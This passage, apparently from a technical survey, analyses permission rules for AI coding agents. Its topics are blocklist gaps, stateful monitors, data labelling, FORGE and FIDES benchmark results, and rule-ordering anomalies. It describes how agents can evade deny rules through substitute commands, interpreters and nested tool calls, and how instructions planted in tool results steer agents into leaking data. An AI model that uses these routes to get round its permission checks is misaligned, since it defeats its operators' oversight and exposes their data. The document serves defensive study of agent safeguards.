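A blocklist's author who learned of the gaps could try to close them by adding rules. Chen and Lin counted how many more commands each list would have to block to fully block an effect on their Debian machine.

| Effect | Fewest additions | Mean | Most additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Creating a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Writing to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
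| Deleting a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copying a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Changing owner or group | 7 | 11 | 12 |
| Changing the mode | 1 | 3 | 13 |

The burden of blocking an effect by name depends on how many programs need that effect for their ordinary work. Few programs change a file's mode, so a blocklist's author could plausibly list them all. Nearly every useful program reads files, and a list that blocked more than 200 of them would leave the agent with few useful programs. A list needed 180 additions on average, and 603 at most, to close the gaps in every effect it targeted.

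The counts for reading may include several forms of the same command, because the test of multi-purpose commands covered only 144 commands across all seven effects. If so, a blocklist could use fewer rules by blocking whole programs, but each rule would also block more harmless uses.

The table also covers only one machine on one day. Installing a package can add commands that no existing rule mentions, and a developer's laptop usually has more software than a fresh Debian image.

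### What the authors were trying to block

The measured rates are lower bounds in that a better search could only find more gaps. The model will have missed some uses, but every use it found worked when ShellSieve ran it, so the gaps are real. The search also considered only single commands, without pipes or sequences, and assumed that the harness matches every rule without error.

The study did not test network effects, because that would have required simulated servers. It therefore has no figure for lists meant to stop an agent from sending data to a stranger, which is one of the things a cautious user would most want to prevent.

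Chen and Lin infer what a blocklist's author wanted to block from the commands on the list, which can overstate the author's intent. Suppose someone blocks a download program to keep the agent off the network. The same program can write a file, so under Chen and Lin's definitions the author also meant to block file writing, and every other program that can write the same file counts as a gap. The author would probably not see that as a failure.

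Chen and Lin defend the inference by arguing that a blocklist's author who cares about an effect will have blocked at least one command for it, and that authors keep their lists short because broad ones get in the way of work. Both arguments seem right, but neither rules out the case of the download program. The rates are best read as the share of lists that block an effect in one form and leave it available in another. They may overstate how often a list fails to do what its author wanted.

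Most modes send a command that the blocklist misses for review before it can run. Chen and Lin reply that people approve 93% of such requests, a figure they take from Anthropic, so most of the protection has to come from the blocklist.

Many projects contain a file called `CLAUDE.md`, which gives some evidence of developers' intentions through plain-language instructions to the model, such as never to put customer secrets in logs. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 of these files and found 870 security instructions. Only about 4–16% had a matching built-in control in Claude Code, depending on how closely the control had to fit. For example, a deny rule can cover an instruction not to run a particular publishing command, but no built-in control can recognize a customer secret in a log.

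Yan did not compare the instructions with the same projects' blocklists, and classified them only by whether a suitable control exists, not by whether it always works. An instruction can therefore count as matched even if the agent could get the same result with another command. Still, the low share suggests that a blocklist contains only the part of an author's intentions that fits the format, so anyone who infers those intentions from the list will miss the rest.

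### A known weakness that is hard to see

Incomplete blocklists are a much older problem than AI agents. MITRE's Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of recurring software faults, has listed them as *CWE-184* since 2006. The entry, called "Incomplete Blacklist" until 2020, covers any protection that relies on an incomplete list of disallowed inputs. Its examples include web filters, mail programs and, more recently, an AI agent platform whose list failed to stop command injection.

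MITRE's explanation, which closely resembles the popularity result, is that developers use blocklists as a quick fix instead of dealing with the underlying cause, and that the lists often cover only the best-known bad inputs. MITRE advises against relying on blocklists alone. It suggests using them to detect suspicious activity and using other protections, such as lists of acceptable input, to enforce restrictions.

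The weakness also appears in the code of agent software. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, studied 446 published security advisories for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own machine. Sixteen concerned incomplete blocklists. They wrote new detection rules for two programs that analyse source code without running it. The better program flagged the affected files in 77.1% of all the advisories, but in only half of those about incomplete blocklists.

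The fault is hard to spot in review because it is a missing entry. Zhang and colleagues explain that the faulty code looks the same as correct code unless the reviewer knows what the list was supposed to contain. Similarly, a reviewer who sees eight deny rules in a settings file can check their spelling, but can't tell whether a ninth is missing without a separate statement of the effect the rules should prevent.

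Few projects seem to write down a policy, and research has done little to help them. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the reviewed papers assumes the policy's author is honest, and that none deals with mistakes the author makes in writing it.

### Tools that can do almost anything

With a fixed set of narrow tools, somebody could in principle list what each one does. A general-purpose tool such as the shell makes that impossible. Through the shell, an agent can also run interpreters, such as Python's, which accept any code, including code the agent has just written. There is no limit to the number of different programs that can delete a given file, so no list can include every member of *P*(*o*).

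More elaborate patterns don't solve this. Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether running it will have a given effect. A checker can recognize some dangerous programs and refuse everything it can't analyse, but it can't correctly classify every program from its text.

One response is to block the interpreters themselves. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list with roughly this purpose. According to Chen and Lin, who reconstructed it by experiment, it contains 19 commands that can run arbitrary code, including language interpreters, package managers and shells. The second model must review these commands even if a user's rules allow them. This list had the same kind of gap as the lists it was meant to support. Chen and Lin found that it lacked a standard program, present on every Unix system, that can also run arbitrary code, and they reported this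 to Anthropic.

General-purpose programs are also difficult to identify, because many have one well-known use and several that few people remember. Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, tested the command checkers of eight coding agents and found that all eight approved some programs considered read-only even when those programs were used to write files or start other programs.

### What Claude Code's matcher does about it

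Anthropic has narrowed the gap by making the matcher recognize more spellings of the same command and connect some tools that have the same effect.

According to Anthropic, besides splitting compound commands and removing wrappers, Claude Code applies a deny rule when the matching command is inside another command or in the body of a loop. A deny rule also matches when the command begins by setting any environment variable, while an allow rule matches only if the variable is one of certain variables known to be safe. Claude Code's handling of ambiguous server names favors refusal in the same way.

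Rules that apply across tools address substitution more directly. In Claude Code, a user can deny reading a path instead of denying a command. The rule then covers Claude Code's file-reading tools, the shell file commands that Claude Code recognizes, and files that the shell opens through redirection, which feeds a file into a program or saves a program's output to a file. It also blocks the Edit and Write tools on that path. If a path is a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file, a deny rule applies when either the link or its target matches.

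Rules of this kind name the path to protect, so one rule covers many commands. But Claude Code can apply them only when it can determine which file a call will touch. They don't cover a program that opens files on its own, and Anthropic describes the coverage of its own reading tools as best-effort. The read rule doesn't cover the built-in tool that edits notebooks, so Anthropic advises adding an edit rule for any path that no tool may change.

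Anthropic added several of these checks one at a time. The documentation lists separate version numbers for the checks on the Write tool, on files that the shell reads through redirection, and on one command that writes files. This looks much like completing a blocklist, except that the vendor does it once for all its users.

Even with these checks, Anthropic does not call a deny rule on a shell command a security boundary. It refers users to the sandbox for limits that must hold regardless of the command's text.

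Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* takes a similar position on the agents in its editor, Visual Studio Code, calling automatic approval "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". If a command is set to `false` in the approval rules, the editor asks for approval instead of blocking the command. A lecture on agent permissions at UT Austin describes deny patterns on command text as "guardrails against accidents".

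That description seems about right for an agent acting in good faith. But the protection depends on the agent's habits, which a new model, an unusual task or planted instructions could change.

### Blocking the whole shell

If rules on individual commands fail to stop an action, one option is to block the shell tool itself. This removes the largest source of other ways to perform the action, and it works well for an agent that has a few narrow tools and doesn't need a shell.

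Some evidence suggests that narrow tools are often hard to replace. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) tested whether agents notice that a task has become impossible, and it created such tasks by removing tools that a heuristic had marked as critical. In about 95% of the 283 cases checked, no remaining tool could complete the task. The heuristic selected tools that seemed indispensable, so the figure doesn't apply to tools in general, but it shows that removing the right name from a fixed catalogue can remove the ability to do the task.

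A coding agent loses much more without a shell. Google's *Shell tool (run_shell_command)* calls the shell the "primary mechanism" for the Gemini CLI agent to act on its environment beyond simple file edits. Without it, the agent could still change code but would need a separate tool for every other job, such as running tests, building the program or installing a library.

Li measured how narrowing the shell affects agents' ability to complete harmless tasks. The gate accepted only a restricted part of the shell language and checked programs' arguments against written specifications of what they may do. Across ten models, agents completed 74 of 100 tasks with the gate and 93 without it. Most of the loss came from smaller models, and six frontier models completed all 36 of their standard development tasks with the gate in place. A capable model can apparently adapt to a narrower shell. Agents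 would presumably complete fewer tasks with no shell at all, unless they had other tools for the same work.

Tools that replace the shell can still let an agent run code of its choice. A tool that runs the project's tests, for example, executes whatever code the test files contain, and the agent may be able to edit those files. The shell may also be available under another name. Claude Code's documentation mentions three built-in tools that run commands (Bash, PowerShell and Monitor), and an outside server can offer another. Someone who wants an agent without a shell has to check whether each tool can run commands.

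A blocked tool can remain available through a permitted one. *Reconfigurable Action Theories* (2026) describes a test of an agent harness called Pi with a search tool from an outside server. Pi left the search tool off the list of tools the model could call and rejected a direct call to it. The model could still run the search by calling a second tool that ran it internally, because one of Pi's settings permitted this.

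Pi allows such internal calls by design, and they have good uses. But a user who hid the search tool to prevent searches would have prevented only direct ones. When the server withdrew the search tool, the internal call failed too.

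## How permitted calls add up to a forbidden result

A blocklist could name every tool that sends messages, but most messages are harmless. Whoever writes the list usually wants to stop the agent from sending particular content, and whether a message contains that content depends on what the agent did earlier.

### One verdict per call

Many organizations would want, for example, to stop an agent from sending anything out after it has read confidential data. Suppose an agent uses `read_record` to answer staff questions about customers and `send_message` to mail out a newsletter. The table compares what the team wants with what name-based rules can enforce.

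| Gate | Read only | Send only | Send, then read | Read, then send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the team wants | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stops before sending |
| Allow both tools | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Block `send_message` | Runs | Stops | Stops before sending | Stops before sending |
| Block `read_record` | Stops | Runs | Stops before reading | Stops before reading |

Blocking either tool loses legitimate work, and allowing both permits the leak. More rules of the same kind don't help. Let *g*(*c*) be 1 if the rules let call *c* run and 0 if they don't. A run of calls $c_1, \dots, c_n$ goes through in full only if

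$$g(c_1) \cdot g(c_2) \cdots g(c_n) = 1$$

A name-based gate ignores the order of calls. Reading and then sending breaks the restriction, while sending and then reading obeys it, but both sequences use the same two calls, so the gate must allow both or block both. A rule that checks the message's text might catch some leaks, but the text often doesn't show where it came from.

Agentao's rules can also check the state of the running system. If the harness stored in that state whether the agent had read a confidential record, adding one condition to a rule would enforce the restriction.

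The team could also make `send_message` an ask rule and let a person decide. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which that person sees nothing wrong. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into `report.csv` and then ask to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved both the tool and the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognize it only from earlier events, whereas a local violation is evident from the call and its arguments.

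Eighty volunteers approved or refused such requests, 20 on each of four interfaces. Those who saw an ordinary prompt describing only the next action approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests. Those shown the exact arguments approved 52, and those shown a full log with the user's original instruction approved 39. Participants using the fourth interface, which combined the pending action and its history in one statement, approved 29, but the difference between 39 and 29 could be chance. Half of all the requests were unsafe, so people who rarely see an unsafe request at work may well be less alert.

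Describing each of 20 tools once, by what it reads and where it sends data, takes only 20 entries. Listing the forbidden sequences instead would mean reviewing 20 × 19 = 380 ordered pairs of different tools and 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ordered triples. A twenty-first tool would add another 40 pairs and 1,140 triples. The lists that Chen and Lin collected had about eight rules each, so it seems unlikely that anyone would review thousands of combinations by hand.

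### What a gate with memory can enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program before a forbidden one. Firewalls belong to this class, and so does an agent's gate. Schneider defines a policy as a test on the whole set of runs a system can produce. A monitor can enforce it only if it meets three conditions, where *p*(*x*) means that run *x* is acceptable:

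- The policy judges every run by itself: a set of runs *S* is acceptable exactly when *p*(*x*) holds for each *x* in *S*.
- Nothing that happens later repairs a violation: if *p*(*x*) fails for a partial run *x*, it fails for every continuation of *x*.
- Every violation shows after finitely many steps: if *p*(*x*) fails, it already fails for some finite opening part of *x*.

Policies that meet all three are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens. The monitor must also be able to stop the bad thing. For example, it cannot enforce a limit on how many seconds a user waits for a resource, because it cannot stop time from passing.

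The read-then-send restriction qualifies, and Schneider uses a version of it as the first worked example. The monitor needs two states:

| Current state | Agent reads a file | Agent sends a message | Any other step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No file read yet | Runs; state changes to "file read" | Runs | Runs |
| File read | Runs | Monitor stops it | Runs |

A name rule corresponds to a monitor with one state. A monitor with two states is enough here, however long the run is, and it doesn't require a list of call sequences.

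The monitor still has to recognize every way of sending a message. Schneider warns that the definition of "send" must include them all, even any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Blocking a tool by name runs into the same difficulty if the agent also has a shell that can do the same thing.

Finance has an older restriction of this kind, which Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, turned into a formal model in 1989. An analyst with inside knowledge of one company must not advise its competitor. The model groups files by company, and groups competing companies into conflict-of-interest classes. It also keeps a table *N*, in which *N*(*u*, *r*) is true if user *u* has opened file *r*. Writing *y* for a file's company and *x* for its class, user *u* may open a new file *t* only if

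$$\text{for every file } r \text{ with } N(u,r): \quad y_r = y_t \ \text{ or } \ x_r \neq x_t$$

A new analyst may open any file. After opening a file on Oil Company-A, the analyst can still open files on Bank-A but not on Oil Company-B. Starting with Oil Company-B blocks Oil Company-A in the same way. The same request may therefore be allowed or denied under the same rules, depending on which files the analyst has already opened.

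Brewer and Nash argue that fixed clearances cannot enforce a rule that depends on which files someone has already read. They use the Bell–LaPadula model from military security as their comparison, which checks a user's clearance against a file's classification. If an analyst falls ill and a colleague has to take over, the clearances don't show whether the colleague has already read a competitor's file. A monitor that records past access can check this. Basin (2012) refines Schneider's account and counts history-based access control among the safety properties.

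A guard can also keep a running total of what an agent discloses. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave a calendar task to an agent built on Qwen3-30B. Each disclosure was permissible by itself, but the user had agreed only to a limited total. Without a guard, the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. A guard that compared each call with the task's stated purpose left 20 failures. A guard that added up the disclosures left none and blocked no harmless runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

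### Labels that follow the data

The two-state monitor is crude because once the agent has read one file, it can't send even an unrelated newsletter. Labeling the data is more precise. The harness labels data when it enters, for instance as confidential or as coming from an untrusted source. Whatever the agent makes from that data inherits the label, and the harness checks the label against the destination before an outgoing call.

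Hossain and colleagues write the inheritance step as a rule on ancestry. If the agent makes an item *z′* from inputs $z_1, \dots, z_k$, then

$$L(z') \supseteq L(z_1) \cup \dots \cup L(z_k)$$

where *L* is the set of sources an item may derive from. In the invoice case, `report.csv` inherits "raw invoice rows", which the user's instruction excludes, so the gate can refuse to send it. The rule is deliberately cautious, because it keeps the ancestry of every input even if the agent copied nothing from it.

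Detection depended heavily on memory in their tests. The full monitor caught 69 of 80 scripted cumulative violations. It caught 48 without the links between items and 16 without any accumulated state.

Hossain and colleagues tested the monitor as a gate with two small models, running each on 24 attack scenarios and 24 matching harmless ones, five times each. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gate reduced the runs with unsafe effects from 52 to 6 out of 120, while completed harmless runs fell only slightly, from 104 to 100. The results for Qwen3-8B were similar. In these tests, the gate had a complete record of events. When part of the record was missing and the gate refused whatever it couldn't trace, agents completed only 76.7% of harmless runs.

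Labels are harder to track through a language model than through a spreadsheet. Anything in the model's context may influence what it writes next, so one confidential document can pass its label to every later output. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that FIDES, an agent design from 2025, addresses this by selectively hiding tool results from its planner. FIDES's policy labels data for confidentiality and for integrity (whether the data comes from a trusted source). It blocks consequential calls when the context contains untrusted content, and blocks the disclosure of confidential data to unauthorized destinations.

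### Checking a set of tools before the session starts

A system can also label the tools and reject a dangerous combination before the agent makes any call. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, a July 2026 paper by Chris Schneider (Microsoft AI), Faujdar and colleagues, describes a compositor that does this. The paper's opening example is a file reader and a web client that each pass their own security checks but together can post an internal document to an outside server.

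Every tool in this system has a policy with six parts. They are the security controls that apply to it, the highest sensitivity of data it handles, whether that data must stay inside the organization, the direction in which it moves data, the network zones it may run in, and the longest session it may join. Sensitivity has four levels: Public, Internal, Confidential and Restricted. For a requested set of tools, the compositor takes the strictest value of each part. With *C* for sensitivity, *φ* for the flag that keeps data inside, *Z* for zones and *τ* for session length, the merged policy includes

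$$C = \max_i C_i, \quad \phi = \max_i \phi_i, \quad Z = \bigcap_i Z_i, \quad \tau = \min_i \tau_i$$

The compositor rejects the set if, for example, *C* is Confidential or higher and one of the tools sends data outside. It also rejects the set if *Z* is empty. Adding a tool can only tighten the merged policy.

Checking every pair of tools would not be enough. For example, if three tools may run in zones {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C} respectively, each pair shares a zone, but no zone allows all three.

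A second phase runs alongside the agent. It looks up the sensitivity of each file or record as the agent opens it, and sets the session's sensitivity level to the highest found so far. If the agent has opened data that must stay inside and then calls an outbound tool, the system ends the session.

Schneider and colleagues tested the first phase on all 120 pairs and 560 triples of 16 policies, which together governed 32 tools. In the default mode, which requires every tool to have clearance for the most sensitive data in the set, the compositor rejected 79.2% of pairs and 95.5% of triples. In a looser mode without that requirement, it rejected 42.5% of pairs and 60.5% of triples.

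These are shares of tool combinations, not of tasks, and they depend on how the catalogue rates each tool. The catalogue still gives some idea of how the restrictions would affect a team's work, because it includes tools named as in Claude Code. It rates `Read` as Confidential and `Bash` as Restricted, so the default mode rejects any session that can both read files and run shell commands. The looser mode permits that pair but still rejects `Read` with `WebFetch`, even for someone who wants to look up an error message while reading public code, so the team must again give up one of two useful tools. The catalogue also rates `Bash` as internal-only, so the protection holds only if something else keeps the shell off the network.

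The second phase was demonstrated in three walkthroughs but not measured in a trial. In the first walkthrough, an agent that touches only public data posts its summary to Slack. In the second, an agent queries salary records, and the system stops it when it tries to upload a file to the cloud. In the third, an agent reads a restricted memo and then can't reach an outside service. Under the published rules, the first phase would have rejected all three sessions at the start because each combines internal tools with an outbound one, so the walkthroughs show the second phase alone. The second phase seems more useful than the first because it judges an agent by what it has read rather than what it might read.

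For workflows that trigger too many rejections, Schneider and colleagues suggest using shorter chains of tools, each with its own check. If one chain reads data and the next sends it, the operator has to pass the data's sensitivity on to the second chain, or the two chains together can do what the check was meant to block.

### Rules over recorded history

Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE, which stores the history itself as a graph. Each message, tool call and result is a node, with an arrow to any later event that may depend on it. When the agent attempts an action, FORGE collects every earlier event it may depend on, directly or indirectly, and applies a policy written in Datalog, a logic language from database research. A rule that denies the action overrides one that allows it.

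In their main example, a user asks an agent to summarize a vendor's document. The document contains planted instructions. The agent reads it, opens a sensitive internal file, and then tries to email someone outside. The policy marks an event *e* as tainted if it is untrusted input, or if it depends on a tainted event *e′*:

$$\text{Tainted}(e) \Leftarrow \text{Untrusted}(e)$$
$$\text{Tainted}(e) \Leftarrow \text{DependsOn}(e,e') \wedge \text{Tainted}(e')$$

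Two rules of the same form mark events that carry a secret. One more rule uses both marks to judge an action *a*:

$$\text{Deny}(a) \Leftarrow \text{ExternalSend}(a) \wedge \text{Tainted}(a) \wedge \text{HasSecret}(a)$$

The email depends on both files, so FORGE blocks it. If the email depended only on the vendor's document, FORGE would allow the same call.

Rules of this kind can also make a permission depend on earlier steps. With name-based rules, a programmer can only allow `git push`, block it, or be asked about it every time. In a trial with Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, FORGE blocked the push until security scans had covered every recent edit.

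FORGE covers only the channels its developers have connected to it, and the policy has to exist before the session starts. Its graph is also conservative, because it counts every reply from the model as depending on all the messages in the model's context.

The most informative test used AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in tool results. A GPT-4o agent completed five rounds, each with 97 harmless tasks and 949 runs under attack. Every row of the table includes a simple defense that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results.

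| Added defense | Harmless tasks completed | User's task completed under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| List of allowed tools, chosen by a model for each request | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% |
| FIDES's label policy, run in FORGE | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| FORGE's own policy | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

FORGE's own policy and the FIDES policy both stopped nearly all attacks, but they also stopped the agent from completing some harmless tasks it otherwise completed: about a quarter of them under FORGE's policy and about 60% under FIDES's. The difference probably comes from how the policies treat untrusted content. FIDES's policy blocks consequential calls once such content is in the context, while FORGE's policy checks whether the user asked for the effect and where the call's arguments came from. The FIDES figures are for its policy running inside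 FORGE, not for FIDES's own planner.

The second row shows that a gate can help even without memory. A list of tool names, fitted to each request, stopped most of the attacks at about half the cost of FORGE's policy, presumably because many of the attackers' goals needed a tool that the user's task did not. Such a list can't help when the task itself needs both the tool that reads and the tool that sends.

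Remembering earlier calls doesn't always reduce the number of tasks an agent finishes. Palumbo and colleagues also tested FORGE on simulated customer service with three frontier models. One rule blocked baggage bookings for customers who had never asked for any. With FORGE, average completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on retail tasks. When FORGE blocks a call, it gives the agent the reason, so the agent can correct the mistake and continue.

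### Leaks that no single run reveals

Fred Schneider's first condition excludes policies that compare one run with another. Exact control of information flow requires such a comparison, because whether one value influenced another depends partly on what would have happened if the first had been different.

Pandey and colleagues give the example of a scheduling assistant that may reveal which hours are free but not why the others are busy. In two runs with the same free hours, the assistant offers slot 10 when a particular busy hour is an ordinary meeting and slot 11 when that hour is a confidential interview. Either offer is fine by itself, and only comparing the two shows that the offer varied with the hidden reason.

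The policy requires any two runs with the same task and the same free hours to disclose the same thing. A run compared only with itself always passes, so a monitor that checks one run at a time must either miss every violation or stop some runs that break no rule.

Pandey and colleagues had nine language models judge the assistant's calls one at a time. Eight never blocked a call in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked a call in three of its 30 trials, close to its rate on a harmless control. When given both runs together, eight models flagged the problem in all 30 trials and the other flagged it in 17. None of the six agent guards the researchers surveyed compares runs. Based on its published design, they judge that FIDES covers seven of the eight kinds of failure they define but misses this one.

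It isn't clear how much this matters in practice. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no such leak in 80 trials of the scheduling task. A team could also prevent the leak by giving the assistant only the free and busy hours, so the reasons never enter its context.

### Permissions spread over several agents

When two agents share files or messages, one can read data and the other can send it. If each agent's gate has a separate memory, neither gate records the full forbidden sequence.

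Brewer and Nash described the same problem between people. User-A may read the files of Oil Company-A and Bank-A, and User-B those of Oil Company-B and Bank-A. If User-A copies something from Oil Company-A's files into the bank's, User-B can read it there, although the wall should keep one person from knowing both oil companies' secrets. Brewer and Nash's remedy lets a user write to a company's files only if that user can read no other company's confidential files, so someone who has read two companies' confidential files can write to neither. In *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, Sandhu (1992) found their model too restrictive for practical systems.

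Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes counting what a group of agents can do together. The theory draws an arrow from agent *U* to agent *V* if *U* can write something that *V* reads, or if the two can exchange messages. It leaves out an arrow if the actions involved lie close together in the organization and touch nothing very sensitive, with a threshold that the organization sets. An agent's effective autonomy is then

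$$E(U) = \bigcup_{V \text{ reachable from } U} A(V)$$

where *A*(*V*) is the set of actions that *V* may take, and *U* counts as reachable from itself.

The theory flags a pair of agents in three situations:

- An agent with approval power can influence the agent whose access it approves.
- An agent that needs approval can influence the agent that grants it.
- One agent can influence another, and the actions within their reach extend into two areas that policy keeps apart, such as finance and production.

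In Parisel's example of the second situation, one agent writes to a queue of review evidence, and another reads the queue and decides whether to release what the first agent wants. A reviewer who checked each agent's permissions separately could easily approve both. Parisel reports no experiment, and the theory makes worst-case assumptions. It treats every reachable action as usable and every message channel as two-way, so it would probably flag many harmless arrangements.

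FORGE puts several agents into one graph, and Palumbo and colleagues tested this on MALADE, a system of five agents that looks for links between drugs and side effects. The agents must get approval before they query the US drug-label database, and an approval from an earlier session doesn't count. In 15 trials, the agents made 40 unapproved queries with only instructions in the prompt and none with FORGE. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. Mean running time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds with FORGE, mostly because the agents had to ask for approval and try again.

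### When one call gives the harm away

A name rule can sometimes stop a harmful sequence without further checks, because one of the calls looks dangerous by itself. In the incidents Anthropic described, deleting remote branches and running migrations on a production database were recognizable from the command alone. All nine models in the scheduling test also blocked an obvious case, a message forwarded to an unintended outside recipient, in every trial.

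None of these studies measures how often real incidents result from a combination of permitted calls. Hossain and colleagues wrote 36 attack scenarios and chose to make 12 of them recognizable from a single call. Schneider and colleagues cite tests of 20 open-source agent applications in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities needed more than one tool. Those tests looked specifically for flaws involving several tools, which probably raises the share. A flaw that needs two tools may also end in a call that any sensible blocklist would block.

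Blocking a risky call by name is useful only if the team can do without that call. A team that never wants its agent to delete a remote branch can block the usual command and lose nothing. In the invoice case, the risky call is easy to find, but it is the email to the auditor that the agent is supposed to send. To keep the raw rows from leaving, the team has to check what went into the attachment.

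## How overlapping rules and their order change the verdict

A deny rule can match exactly the calls its author intended and still block none of them, because another rule matches the same calls and takes priority. The settings file still looks fine because it contains the deny rule. *Applying static code analysis to firewall policies* (Zaliva, 2009) describes the same problem in firewalls, where a broad rule can override the narrow one that should protect the firewall's own controls.

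### Four kinds of overlap

A firewall rule has a condition on fields of a packet, such as its source, destination and port, and an action, which is to accept or deny the packet. Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, studied firewalls that check their rules from the top and apply the first match. They describe four anomalies that can arise when two rules overlap.

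Let $M(r)$ be the set of packets, or of tool calls, that rule *r* matches, and let rule *A* stand above rule *B*.

| Anomaly | What the rules match | Actions | In a firewall | In a list of tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadowing | $M(B) \subseteq M(A)$ | Differ | *A* denies all traffic from guests; *B* accepts web traffic from guests | *A* asks about `crm_*`; *B* allows `crm_get_contact` |
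| Generalization | $M(A) \subset M(B)$ | Differ | *A* accepts web traffic from guests; *B* denies all traffic from guests | *A* denies `crm_delete_*`; *B* asks about `crm_*` |
| Correlation | The sets overlap, but neither contains the other | Differ | *A* accepts all traffic from one laptop; *B* denies all traffic to the payroll server | *A* allows `crm_*`; *B* denies `*_delete_*` |
| Redundancy | One set contains the other | Same | *A* denies all traffic from guests; *B* denies mail from guests | *A* asks about `crm_*`; *B* asks about `crm_update_*` |

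Al-Shaer and colleagues treat shadowing as a critical error because rule *B* never takes effect. They issue only a warning for generalization because it is often deliberate, since putting a narrow rule above a broad one is the normal way to write an exception.

They also warn about correlation, where two rules overlap but neither covers everything the other matches. In the table's example, `crm_delete_contact` matches both rules, and whichever comes first decides. The overlap isn't written in either rule, so a reader has to notice it to predict the verdict. Two patterns whose only wildcard is at the end can't be correlated, because either one covers the other or no name matches both. Correlation becomes possible when somebody puts a wildcard elsewhere in a pattern or adds a condition on the arguments.

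A rule is redundant if removing it changes no verdict, as with *B* in the table's example. If the narrower rule comes first, it is redundant unless a rule between the two overlaps it and has a different action. Al-Shaer and colleagues count redundancy as an error because extra rules slow a firewall down. The slowdown hardly matters for an agent with eight rules, but a duplicate can still mislead someone who deletes one of two block rules and expects the tool to work again.

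A fifth anomaly, irrelevance, involves only one rule, which matches no traffic that could pass through the firewall. The equivalent for an agent is a rule for a tool it doesn't have, perhaps because the provider has renamed the tool.

### Three rules and six verdicts

Suppose a sales team wants its agent to look up contacts freely, never delete anything from the customer database, and ask before doing anything else there. The team writes three rules:

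1. Deny `crm_delete_*`
2. Ask about `crm_*`
3. Allow `crm_get_contact`

A call to `crm_delete_contact` matches rules 1 and 2, and a call to `crm_get_contact` matches rules 2 and 3. The verdicts depend on how the harness chooses between matching rules.

| How the harness decides | `crm_delete_contact` | `crm_get_contact` | Rule with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First match, order 1-2-3 | Deny | Ask | 3 |
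| First match, order 3-2-1 | Ask | Allow | 1 |
| Last match, order 1-2-3 | Ask | Allow | 1 |
| Last match, order 3-2-1 | Deny | Ask | 3 |
| Deny, then ask, then allow (Claude Code) | Deny | Ask | 3 |
| Deny, then allow, then ask (Docker Agent) | Deny | Allow | None |

In the second and third rows, the deny rule is ignored without warning. The agent asks to delete a contact, and a person who takes this for a routine request may approve it. If rule 2 had allowed `crm_*` instead of requiring approval, the deletion would have run without anyone seeing it.

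The three rules can be ordered in six ways. Under first match, the deny rule has no effect in the three orders where rule 2 comes before rule 1, and the team gets everything it wanted only in the two orders where rule 2 comes last. Under last match, the counts are the same but the positions are reversed, so the team gets everything it wanted only when rule 2 comes first.

Docker Agent's order works for this team because the team's exception is an allow rule, but it would not work for a team whose exception is an ask rule. With the rules "allow `crm_*`" and "ask about `crm_export_*`", Claude Code asks before an export, while Docker Agent exports the data without asking.

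Let *D*, *K* and *A* be the sets of calls that match at least one deny, ask or allow rule, respectively.

| Product | Asks about | Allows |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | $K \setminus D$ | $A \setminus (D \cup K)$ |
| Docker Agent | $K \setminus (D \cup A)$ | $A \setminus D$ |

The two products therefore disagree only on the calls in $(A \cap K) \setminus D$, which match an ask rule and an allow rule but no deny rule. Someone who moves a rule list from Claude Code to Docker Agent should check those calls first, because they will no longer trigger a prompt.

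### First match, last match and strictest match

Firewalls use both conventions that depend on rule order, first match and last match. Zaliva's example is the firewall pf, which by default applies the last matching rule. One rule blocks all incoming traffic, and a later rule allows traffic to port 22 on one local network. A packet for port 22 on that network matches both rules and gets through. Under first match, the first rule would block it. A pf rule can also include the keyword `quick`, which ends the search when that rule matches, so a single list can mix both conventions.

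The coding agent OpenCode, like pf, applies the last matching rule in a single ordered list, so it recommends putting broad rules first and exceptions after them. In its documentation's example, the first rule requires approval for all shell commands, and later rules allow `git status` and `git diff` and deny `git push`. If the broad rule were moved to the end, it would override the other three, and `git push` would prompt a person for approval instead of failing.

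OpenCode handles operations that touch several files differently. It applies the last matching rule to each file separately, then blocks the whole operation if any file is denied.

OpenAI's Codex ignores the order of its rules. Each rule has one of three decisions, `forbidden`, `prompt` or `allow`, and Codex applies the strictest one among the rules that match. This gives the same verdicts as Claude Code's fixed order. A rule without a decision counts as `allow`, which lets the command run outside the sandbox without a prompt. Someone who adds a rule to block a command but forgets to include a decision therefore permits the command instead.

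| Product | Which matching rule decides | Does position matter? | Can an allow rule make an exception to a broad block? |
|---|---|---|---|
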